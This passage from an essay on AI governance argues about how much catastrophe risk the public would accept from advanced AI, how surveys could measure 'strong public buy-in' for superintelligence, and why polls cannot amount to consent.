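Averages are a poor way to express what these respondents wanted. The AI system described earlier, with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, would count as safer than aviation by this measure. Few people who asked for AI to be as safe as an airliner can have meant to approve such a system. It is also easy to demand aviation's safety record if nobody mentions the trade-offs needed to meet it.

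*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the maximum probability of catastrophe that a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. A much simpler calculation shows why the size of the benefit matters. Suppose someone rates death at 0, life today at 10 and life with advanced AI at 11. If they care only about their own prospects, they should accept a probability of death *p* as long as 11 × (1 − *p*) is at least 10, which allows a risk of up to about 9%. If AI would raise the rating only to 10.1, the limit is about 1%.

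The same paper notes that some leaders of AI companies have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 to 25%, which would be too high even for the larger benefit. Anyone who also cares about their children or later generations would set a lower limit.

A survey could test people's tolerance by giving random groups different probabilities of catastrophe, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and the same description of the benefits. If support rose steadily as the risk fell, researchers could estimate the highest risk a majority would accept. If support hardly changed, respondents were probably expressing a general feeling about AI, and a regulator shouldn't turn their answers into a numerical limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes setting acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI through structured public deliberation, because engineers can't choose them and companies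 shouldn't certify themselves.

### Measuring "strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

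Requiring both conditions is sensible, since it leaves the technical assessment to scientists and the value judgement to the public. But the statement doesn't define buy-in, and someone who wanted a particular answer could choose the measure that gave it. A convincing survey would have to do at least the following:

- question random samples in many countries, including those with no frontier developers
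- tell people the estimated chance of catastrophe, how far experts disagree and what benefits they expect
- put the question in opposite wordings to different halves of the sample, and find a majority for going ahead in both
- get similar results over several years

Repeating surveys matters because opinion can change quickly. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Organisers could also check whether support lasts after people deliberate, since deliberation can change people's views considerably.

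"Strong" presumably means more than a bare majority, but any threshold short of unanimity leaves some people out. If 70% of the world's nearly six billion adults agreed, about 1.8 billion would not have agreed. On present evidence, the condition is far from met, at least in the United States. Americans haven't clearly endorsed the ban either, since the AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred mandatory safeguards to both a ban and no regulation.

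### Using polls to test a claimed mandate

Austin quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, and replies that the vast majority of people would refuse this trade. The polls only partly support Austin's reply, because no pollsters asked people about this trade, and Altman may not have been thinking of catastrophes. But the 86% who want independent standards and the 74% who have little or no trust in AI executives are good evidence against any developer's claim that the public has already agreed to let companies decide.

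A reliable poll can refute a claim about what the public thinks, but it cannot establish the public's consent. The 1,202 people Quinnipiac interviewed spoke only for themselves, and even if all of them had accepted the risk, more than 260 million other American adults would not have been asked. The respondents also could not really refuse, because no developer had to stop if they said no.

A favourable poll also cannot bind the people who disagree with it, because nobody has authorised the sample to decide for them. A large and stable majority could give legislators a good reason to permit a risk, but until they did, a developer would have no more authority to impose it than before the poll.
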